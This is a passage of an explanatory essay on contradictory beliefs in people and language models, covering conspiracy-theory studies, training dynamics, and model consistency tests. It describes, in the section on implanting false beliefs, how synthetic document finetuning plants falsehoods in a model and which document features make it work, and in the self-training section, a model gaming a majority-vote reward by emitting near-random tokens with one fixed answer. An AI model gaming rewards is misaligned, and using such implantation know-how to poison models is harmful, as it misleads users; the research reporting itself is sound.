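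Norby then considers a law that fragmentationists might offer, which is that if you believe something and the fragment containing it is active, you will be disposed to act as if it is true. He objects that an "active" fragment is just one that is guiding behaviour, so the law amounts to saying that people act as if something is true when they act as if it is true. If psychologists discover what triggers each belief, they can state those triggers without mentioning fragments.

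The weaker claim that believers act on each belief in at least some circumstances doesn't distinguish belief from other mental states. Suppose someone tells Norby that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. Norby knows the tooth isn't gold, but he goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. He acts in some circumstances as if the tooth were gold, without believing it.

Elga and Rayo agree that an access table with too many narrow situations would merely list dispositions. They want the rows to be detailed enough to account for as much behaviour as possible but broad enough to describe it systematically. Lewis's maps seem to meet this standard. Someone who has only seen Lewis point north from the train can predict that he will also point along the tracks for Ottawa and expect the evening sun to come through the side windows. Norby's objection is more serious when a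 theorist invents a new fragment after each surprising answer, because then no behaviour could count against the theory. His point about reminders is also a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who need evidence of separate stores, not just of uneven recall.

### Old ideas alongside new ones

Some contradictions may last for decades because people learn a new theory without losing the old one. Young children think the sun goes round the earth because it looks that way. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) examines what happens to such ideas when people learn the science.

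In a study published the next year, they tested 150 college students on 200 statements about subjects such as astronomy, evolution and genetics, as Scientific American reported. Half of the statements were consistent with naive ideas and half weren't. For instance, "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight" are both true, but the second is counterintuitive. According to Shtulman and Young's *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, people judged the counterintuitive statements more slowly and less accurately than closely matched intuitive ones. Shtulman and a colleague later gave a similar test to 104 adults whose average age was about 20 and to another 48 whose average age was 65. The older group had learned the science more than forty years earlier, but the naive ideas still interfered with their answers.

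These experiments are good evidence that the old ideas survive in some form, but it is less clear that people still *believe* them. In the Stroop test, people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, but nobody thinks the ink is red. A student who hesitates over whether the earth goes round the sun may likewise be suppressing an answer she doesn't believe. There would be stronger evidence that she believes the old idea if it also guided her plans or explanations when she had plenty of time to think.

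When Justin Barrett and Frank Keil asked people directly about God in their 1996 experiments, many said that God can be everywhere and do any number of things at once. The same people then read short stories and answered questions about what they remembered. In one story, a boy whose leg is trapped between rocks in a river prays for help while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and God soon frees him. Many people wrongly remembered that God had finished answering the other prayer before helping the boy, as a busy person would. They made fewer of these mistakes when the stories were about an imaginary supercomputer with similar powers.

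This could mean that people have one concept of God for theological questions and another, more human one for following a story. But the wording of a story can suggest a sequence of events, and people who misremember a story aren't giving a considered opinion. People may also believe that God is everywhere without a clear idea of what that would look like on a riverbank.

### Dead and alive

Psychologists have also looked for people who believe two incompatible conspiracy theories about the same event. In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton asked 137 British students to rate theories about Princess Diana's death from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The higher students rated the theory that she faked her death, the higher they tended to rate the theory that business enemies of the Fayed family killed her. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and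 1 a perfect one. The correlation between ratings of the faked-death theory and the theory that a rogue cell of the secret service killed her was 0.15, just short of statistical significance.

In a second study, 102 students rated theories about Osama bin Laden, whom American forces had reportedly killed a few weeks earlier. Students who gave higher ratings to the claim that he was still alive also tended to give higher ratings to the claim that he was already dead before the raid (a correlation of 0.21). Wood and colleagues thought a broader belief supported both claims, much as Nadia's belief in the council supports her other opinions. Students who suspected a cover-up rated both claims higher, and after the researchers controlled for this suspicion, ratings of one claim no longer predicted ratings of the other. They concluded that believing bin Laden is alive is "apparently no obstacle"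 to believing he has been dead for years.

Hardly anyone in the first study believed that Diana had faked her death (the average rating was 1.52 out of 7), although other researchers cited the result as evidence that conspiracy theorists accept blatant contradictions. In the second study, the average student rated both theories about bin Laden below the midpoint of the scale. Those ratings also combined how much students agreed with each claim, how plausible they found it, and how "worth considering" it seemed. People who don't know what happened can find two incompatible explanations worth considering without contradicting themselves.

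A positive correlation can appear even if nobody believes both theories. Imagine 100 people who rate two theories about Diana from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Opinion | People | "She was murdered" | "She faked her death" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure it was an accident | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Fairly sure it was an accident | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Suspects murder | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Suspects she faked it | 10 | 2 | 4 |

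No one here agrees with both theories, but the correlation across all 100 people is 0.52. Most of them reject both, and these shared low ratings are enough to make the correlation positive. Among the 20 people who doubt that it was an accident, the correlation is −1.

van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested this explanation in four studies with 7,641 adults from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Participants rated pairs of incompatible theories about events such as Hitler's suicide and the 9/11 attacks. They also answered whether they believed the official account. (In the last study, they answered this question after rating the theories, in case it had influenced their ratings.) The researchers then combined the results of all four studies.

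| Group | Average correlation between incompatible theories |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| People who believed the official account | 0.43 |
| People who rejected the official account | −0.13 |
| People who rejected it, where the theories disagreed about whether someone was dead or how they died | −0.25 |

People who rejected the official account of Diana's death mostly leaned towards one alternative. In the British study, they gave an average rating of 3.68 out of 5 to the theory that the government killed her, and 1.31 to the theory that she faked her death.

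There were some exceptions. In the Dutch study, people who rejected the official account of climate change gave positively correlated ratings (0.33) to the claims that it isn't happening and that it is happening but humans aren't causing it. Some of the other groups were very small, and in one study only 29 people rejected the official account of Elvis Presley's death.

Looking only at people who reject the official account also makes a negative correlation more likely, since many of them reject it because they favour some other theory. Counting the people who agree with both of two contradictory theories is a more direct test. Van Prooijen and colleagues found low proportions of such people, and van Prooijen told the Association for Psychological Science that they are "the exceptions, not the rule". These results remove the reason for thinking that conspiracy theorists systematically believe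 contradictions, but they don't refute the idea that suspicion of a cover-up supports several theories at once.

### Professing without believing

Some people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs don't actually believe one of the claims. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual beliefs, which respond to evidence and guide action wherever they are relevant, from what he calls credences, by which he doesn't mean degrees of belief. A religious credence expresses loyalty to a group and provides a moral outlook, but it tends not to guide action when getting things right matters. Suppose a father says that prayer cures every illness but takes his sick son straight to hospital. On Van Leeuwen's view, he might have a religious credence about prayer and a factual belief about medicine, rather than two contradictory factual beliefs.

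In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, Levy denies that we need a second kind of attitude. He is responding to Joseph Sommer, who thinks the difference lies in where the evidence is. The evidence about whether it is raining is outside the window, but the evidence about unemployment is spread over a whole country. Sommer calls such widely spread evidence non-local. He argues that people can reasonably keep beliefs that depend on it when challenged, since they have seen only a fraction of the evidence, and that they often don't act on these beliefs because nothing nearby reminds them to.

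Levy accepts this but thinks it explains only a small part of the problem. He thinks people resist counterarguments mainly because they trust whoever they got the belief from. Even with a mathematical proof, where all the evidence is on the page, most people have to take a mathematician's word for it. People may also fail to act on a belief because it has too little content. Many people who sincerely accept evolution reason about it wrongly, even after studying it at college, because they have learned little more than that all life has a common ancestor. The same could be true of the people who misremembered Barrett and Keil's stories.

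Levy thinks that in other cases people are insincere or mistaken about their own beliefs. He and his colleagues asked about an invented theory that the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of the 104 people who endorsed it, 68% also called man-made global warming a hoax, compared with 14% of the 940 who rejected it. Some of the 104 may have been that credulous, but many were probably joking or not paying attention. In another study, researchers followed up a report that 4% of Americans had swallowed bleach to prevent or treat COVID-19. No cases remained after they removed people who gave absurd answers to other questions, such as having died of a heart attack, and people who had accidentally swallowed cleaning products or ticked the box.

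Levy applies this to "Pizzagate", the theory that senior Democrats were abusing children at a pizzeria in Washington. If the polls were right, several hundred thousand believers lived within an easy drive of the restaurant, but almost nobody tried to rescue the children. Another research team judged that 55% of the people who endorsed the theory were probably insincere, but insincerity can't be the whole explanation, because the other 45% weren't flagged. Levy adds that some people may enjoy a conspiracy theory so much that they wrongly think they believe it.

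### How much inconsistency is too much?

Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that no one could be perfectly consistent. To check 138 logically independent beliefs with a truth table, a computer would have to check 2¹³⁸ combinations of truth values, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Even if it checked each one in the time light takes to cross a proton, the job would take longer than the universe has existed. Cherniak therefore required only that believers remove some of the contradictions that arise and draw some of the useful inferences. Someone who never did so wouldn't have beliefs at all. This standard is realistic but has no exact threshold.

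In *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, Bergamaschi Ganapini instead argues that an attitude is a belief only if detecting a contradiction leads the person to try to restore coherence, or at least causes distress. She rejects the view that a belief must usually respond to evidence and guide action, because it would leave people with too few beliefs. She also rejects the view that sincere assertion is enough, because people can be wrong about what they believe, so it would count too many things as beliefs. (A language model could also easily pass a test based on sincere assertion.)

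Lewis would pass Bergamaschi Ganapini's test, because we would expect him to feel that he had to give up one of his three beliefs once he put them together. She contrasts him with Andrew, who insists that people who clink glasses without making eye contact will have seven years of bad sex. Andrew admits that this is false, and the conflict doesn't bother him, so she concludes that he doesn't believe it. Her test also gives a reply to Norby. Someone who goes along with talk of a gold tooth doesn't feel the pressure to reconcile it with the facts that a believer would feel.

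Part of Bergamaschi Ganapini's evidence comes from research on dissonance, some of which looks weaker since the 2024 replication. The historian with the modest preface is a harder case, because she clearly believes the claims in her book but isn't troubled by their conflict with her preface. Bergamaschi Ganapini could reply that the test applies only when a person can see which few beliefs conflict. The historian doesn't know which of her hundred claims is wrong, and if a reader pointed it out, she would correct it in the next edition.

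## Does training make a language model favour what is true or what hangs together?

When a reader points out a mistake, the historian can go back to the archive and correct her book. A language model in pretraining never gets that kind of correction. The training algorithm only compares the model's probabilities with the next token in the text, and the penalty for each token is

loss = −log P(the token that actually came next).

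Suppose 70 of 100 web pages name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 30 name Sydney. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it 0.99 is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.39. Training reduces loss, so it favours the model that matches the text, including its mistakes.

Training doesn't directly reward consistency either. Most documents are internally consistent, so a model predicts a novel better if it gives the heroine's sister the same name throughout. But an astronomy textbook and a flat-earth forum contradict each other, so the best predictions of their text will too.

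Training could still favour accuracy, because people who get something right give the same answer, while their mistakes often differ. If thousands of people add 47 and 38, their mistakes will include 75, 84 and 95, but the correct answers will all be 85. A model that learns to add will also do better on sums it has never seen, whereas it would have to memorise each careless mistake separately. Learning a rule could also make the model more consistent, since answers that come from one rule tend to fit together. But if everybody followed the same false rule, learning that rule would help the model in the same ways as learning to add.

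### Scattered mistakes and systematic ones

Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small language models from scratch. Each training set had 5,000 maths problems, each appearing twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one set and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

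Krestnikov then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P(all possible wrong solutions)].

A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%, since half of the solutions were correct.

Researchers more often compare the correct answer with one wrong answer, which exaggerates the preference for truth. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over ten wrong answers. The correct answer is ten times as probable as each wrong one, so the model passes every comparison even though it is as likely to be wrong as right.

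| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share against all wrong solutions | Random errors: share against the one in the training text | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution scored higher | False rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

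At 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors. This is a real but modest preference, and the usual pairwise test would have made it look three or four times as large. The smaller models' low scores don't show a preference for error, because small models also assign probability to wrong answers they have never seen. Even on a related set of texts with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64.1%. With a second set of texts, constructed differently, the preference for correct answers appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

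The models showed no preference for the truth over the systematic false rule at any size. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

When errors followed a false rule, the models showed no preference for the truth and favoured the more common solution. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, a model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%. Random errors had less influence. When they outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

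Krestnikov also changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in paragraphs from Wikipedia. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. The altered text is a version of the mirrored atlas, and models whose only contact with the world was through text had no way to reject it.

### An explanation that failed

Krestnikov first thought that compression would explain these results. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and a general rule describes many answers more briefly than a list of unrelated mistakes does. A simple false rule compresses as well as a true one, so training would not favour either. If this is right, the longer a false rule takes to describe, the more probability a model should give to the true answers instead.

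Krestnikov tested false rules that multiplied two numbers correctly and then added an offset from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. As the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one false answer in the training text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every false answer the rule could have given. Models that hadn't learned the table spread probability over its entries, which made the correct answer look stronger in the first comparison.

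Another experiment failed for a similar reason. When the wrong solutions came from two false rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79% of pairs, up from 47%, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48%. Krestnikov had made the increase in pairs won the central argument of the paper's first version, but withdrew that argument.

The table experiment also produced an exception to the main pattern. With only one offset, the false rule was completely systematic, but the correct answer still held 55.6% at the largest size and 62.6% at the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution, so perhaps it fitted badly with the correct arithmetic around it. If so, a false rule must be consistent with the rest of the solution, as well as with itself, to compete with the correct one.

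A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than length of description. Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers the same and varied the method of choosing among them in the training text. When the choice was random, a model with 474 million parameters gave the correct answer 54.9% of the probability. When the choice depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern that a model can learn, the correct answer received only 43.4%. The results were similar with 3.08 billion parameters. But the correct answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer that matched the digit, by 65% to 35%. The models may have become less confident in the correct answer without coming to favour the false system.

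These were small models trained mostly on mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. But the results fit the two-witness model, in which agreement is evidence only if the witnesses are unlikely to make the same mistake. Training filtered out some scattered errors but did not reliably filter out errors that people share.

### Implanting a false belief

A commercial model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so a new falsehood has to compete with everything else it has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, then measured how deeply the model believed them.

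They implanted the claims in three ways. First, they stated the claim in the model's instructions, using the most persuasive of 20 versions that another model had written. Second, they edited selected weights directly to replace one association with another, such as a baking temperature of 350°F with 450°F. The third and most laborious method was synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model describes in detail a world where the claim is true, then writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

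The researchers tested whether the model used a claim elsewhere by giving it tasks that never mentioned the claim. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes software for an oven and allow for the extra heat when it estimates a bakery's repair bill. They tested whether the model still held the claim when challenged by telling it that its recent training had included something false, or by having Claude argue against the claim for four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the claim the same way it represents things it has learned normally.

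Claims placed in the instructions affected the model's answers to indirect questions, but the model often dropped them when challenged. Direct editing did badly on nearly every test. Claims taught through synthetic documents often passed all the tests, depending on how plausible the claim was.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result after training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived challenge, and the strictest probes took it for true |
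| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Survived challenge, and the strictest probes missed three claims out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survived challenge, but the strictest probes could detect it |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way, and probes could detect it |

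Ordinary probes, which the researchers trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. They did so even when the claims came from the instructions and the model soon abandoned them, so passing a probe is not enough to show deep belief. The stricter probes came from an experiment with a smaller model. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims together and trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. Even a successful probe may have detected something other than disbelief. One partly relied on how "normal" a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

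Longer reasoning didn't help models find the error. Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason at length, once wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. Models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning.

### Why blatant falsehoods are brittle

The best predictor of success was how probable the original model rated the false claim. This explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. The fact that a claim was false did little by itself to stop the model from adopting it. For events after its training data ended, the unmodified model often already rated the false version as more probable, because the real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, were surprising.

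A false law of gravity is harder to train into a model than a false claim about whether a particular golfer changed tours, because it conflicts with much more of what the model has learned. The model has seen the correct law in many physics texts, and the orbits of planets and satellites depend on it, whereas almost nothing depends on the golfer's choice of tour. The synthetic documents for each claim came to about 20 million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions.

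The resistance may arise because the model's other beliefs support the true law, as Nadia's belief in the council supported her trust in its cost estimate. Or the true law may just have appeared more often in the model's training data. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. A useful test would use a fact that many pages repeat but on which little else depends, such as the year a famous ship sank.

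The model also relied on some blatant falsehoods in one kind of task but not in another. After training on the false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems, but it could find the error in a text that stated the false law when the researchers asked it to. This resembles Lewis's two maps of Princeton, because the model used a different version of the facts for each task.

### What makes the documents convincing

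In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues examined what made the documents effective, starting with poor ones that sometimes conflicted with the false story, stated it vaguely, and contained giveaways such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the story, or having them state it more directly, greatly strengthened the implanted belief, while making them more realistic helped much less.

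The credibility of the sources had no clear effect on the belief, whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but that edit changed much more of the text than changing the sources did.

Agreement with the story therefore mattered more than signs that the story was true. But a document that conflicts with a claim also means one fewer document supporting it, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of agreement from that of repetition. Variety had a more distinctive effect. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, greater variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions about the claim but greatly improved its use of the claim in other contexts. A model that has seen a false baking temperature in recipes, repair manuals and safety rules has more ways to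 connect that temperature with other things.

### False facts in the prompt

Training on synthetic documents has to be repeated for each new set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever appeared in a marked field of its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the marked field before it. They also included some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood. Then they put new false facts in the field.

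The model counted as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact without saying that the information came from the instructions. The original model did this in 9% of responses to simple questions. The figure rose to 65% with 100 training facts and to 86% with 10,000. One of the false facts was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. To test whether it believed this, the model was asked which city a traveller should visit to reach the highest capital in North America, and what elevation to expect.

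On indirect questions like this one, the new method worked almost as well as separate training for each fact, except for events after the model's original training data ended. But when a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it, the model abandoned the fact more often than models with separate training did.

Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words those activations make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when it dealt with a false fact from its instructions. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't just playing along, although it could presumably do so without activating any word for falsehood.

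A further round of training penalised the model for mentioning its instructions. This raised its scores, but the researchers point out that it might only have taught the model not to mention where the fact came from. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model believed facts from two public datasets less often.

The marked field succeeded, unlike the names of famous institutions, because it always matched the document that followed, so relying on it improved the model's predictions. An institution's name was little help in predicting what a document would claim. In this respect, a model learns to rely on a source because it is predictive, whether or not it is right.

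### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can reward a model for correct answers only if a person or program can identify them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own majority answer as the label instead. The model answers the same question many times, and each response earns a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Developers can even apply this method to test questions, because it never uses the answer key.

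Voting helps when the model is already right more often than not. Suppose that each response to a question is either the correct answer or one particular wrong answer. If each response has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority of 15 responses is correct 79% of the time; if the chance is 40%, the majority is correct 21% of the time. Repeated training makes the leading answer even more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

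The early gains can be large. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's majority answers on a standard set of 500 maths problems went from 66.4% correct to 85.2%. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) set out to explain this result in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model by majority vote on three sets of maths problems. At its peak, the trained model was about twice as accurate on new problems as the original. On two of the sets, it matched a model trained with the correct answers.

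On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun producing a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree with the majority.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 training steps on science questions, a smaller Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. The model could still do the science, but its reward depended only on whether its final answers matched each other.

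He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with other rewards that a model generates for itself, such as rewards for confidence. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy. Collapse was less likely with small sets of problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with only 30 problems, a model's answers to each one soon become consistent and its reward can't rise any further, whereas thousands of new problems keep pushing it towards a shortcut that works for all of them. But avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee improvement. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model trained by majority vote on a small set of competition problems became consistent much faster than one trained on the correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

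### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues explain why training a model on its majority answers can help even on questions where the majority is wrong. Each training step combines the adjustments from hundreds of questions into one change to the weights. Correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, while wrong labels push them in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined change still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

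To test the explanation, they reversed some of the correct labels and compared the direction of the resulting change with the direction under correct labels. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they are at least partly opposite. When they reversed about 20% of the labels at random, the score stayed at 1. When they reversed the same proportion using a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29, and at 31% it was −0.13. As in Krestnikov's experiments, the number of wrong labels mattered much less than whether the errors had something in common.

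Correct labels still gave better results in the end. After 20 steps, the accuracy of majority answers on the 500 maths problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct labels. These runs were too short to show a collapse like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where many questions share a misconception, or where a model returns to the same questions until its errors build up.

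Several measures delay the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that developers can check the model against a small set of correct answers to decide when to stop training, take the votes from the original model instead of the one being trained, or train only on the easiest third of the problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a later method that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Of these measures, only the check against correct answers uses information from outside the model.

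### Labels that support one another

Majority voting treats each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead looked for a whole set of labels that fit together, a method they call internal coherence maximisation. A program starts with a few random labels, such as "true" or "false" for each claim. It then adds and revises labels, usually keeping changes that improve this score:

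score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

The sum measures mutual support, meaning how well the model can predict each label from the rest. The second term counts violations of simple logical rules, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The constant α sets the weight of mutual support relative to contradictions. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels.

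| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (individual people's labels) |

The method also worked on a task that people do badly. When shown two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, people identified the man's post 60% of the time, while the model did so about 80% of the time. Wen and colleagues then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as a version trained on Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

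Most of the method's accuracy came from mutual support among the labels. An older method that looks for a pattern in the model's activations using only simple logical consistency reached 67%, 63% and 53% on the three tasks in the table. Without the logical rules, the researchers' own method did only moderately worse on misconceptions, but on the helpfulness task it nearly always gave every example the same label. Identical labels are easy to predict from one another, so the rules were needed to exclude that solution.

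The method can only bring out a distinction that is already natural to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which poems were better. Its labels matched that reader's taste no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produces the data well.

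The distinction between true and false may not be the one a model draws most naturally. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that work without labels known to be correct. One method repeatedly feeds the model's labels back to it as examples. It produces labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximisation, which they didn't test, and takes less computation. When they added a remark to each maths problem that someone agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points.

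They also gave the model statements from a fact-checking website and asked which were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Labels based on political leaning can support one another just as well as labels based on truth, so a high coherence score wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

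## How consistent are language models, and does inconsistency signal error?

Early language models contradicted themselves on simple tests. In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that models such as Google's BERT often completed "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with the same word. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) collected hundreds of ways to state the same kinds of fact, such as which network first aired a television series, and checked whether models filled in the blank the same way each time. The best model gave matching answers for only about three in five pairs of paraphrases.

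The strongest models now do much better on tests of this kind. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a change of answer. The most capable models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had trained further on a narrow set of examples to study a particular trait often did.

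Smaller models still have trouble with negation. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions of the form "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" and had it answer without reasoning first. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.293 on average when calculated from the model's first-token probabilities, and in 196 pairs the model favoured "no" for both questions. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the sum was off by 0.122, and the model leaned towards "yes" for both. Part of the inconsistency therefore depends on how researchers extract an answer.

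### Do larger models contradict themselves less?

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models lie, which required first establishing what each model believed. They asked about each claim three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the answers conflicted, they recorded the model as having "no belief" about the claim. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often.

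This may be mostly because larger models have learned more facts. Accuracy in the same study rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87). A model that has learned the answer to a question will tend to give it every time, while one that picks at random between two answers has a 1 in 16 chance of giving the same answer five times in a row. The checks therefore don't show that larger models are better at detecting contradictions.

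In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues gave evidence to pretrained models from five families and found that the larger and more capable models also came closer to updating their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires.

### Checking a probability against its parts

A model can avoid outright contradictions and still give probabilities that don't fit together. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on the law of total probability:

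P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z).

The law requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. In one test item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model has to judge which kind each source is from its track record. One source, a gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. The gazette has a 0.258 probability of being careful. The plant has a 0.114 probability of closing if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

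0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The residual is the gap between the model's direct answer and the answer that its own parts imply:

residual = logit(direct answer) − logit(answer from the parts), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

On this scale, called log-odds, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points.

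A question about batteries shows how a residual can arise. A laboratory has records of 300 batteries, 162 from an older production line and 138 from a newer one. Technicians charged 139 of the older batteries slowly, and 110 of these (79.1%) kept most of their capacity. They charged 57 of the newer batteries slowly, and 22 of these (38.6%) did. If someone picked one of the 300 at random and charged it slowly, how likely would it be to keep most of its capacity? DeepSeek V4-Pro gave every part correctly, which implies

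0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

But its direct answer was 0.6735, or 132/196, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. Most of those batteries came from the older line. The residual is 0.724 − 0.426 = 0.30.

A residual could also appear just because a model's answers vary with the wording of a question. Potash therefore asked 60 of the items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that..." and "How likely is it that..." If the three residuals for an item are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, they average zero and the problem is probably noise. If they are all 0.3, the inconsistency is persistent, and asking again won't remove it. Across many items, the estimate is

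(persistent residual)² = average of (each item's mean residual)² − (noise variance / 3).

The subtraction is needed because averaging three noisy residuals still leaves a third of the noise variance, so the mean would rarely be exactly zero even for a perfectly coherent model.

| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Average error against the truth | Correlation between residual and error |
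|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
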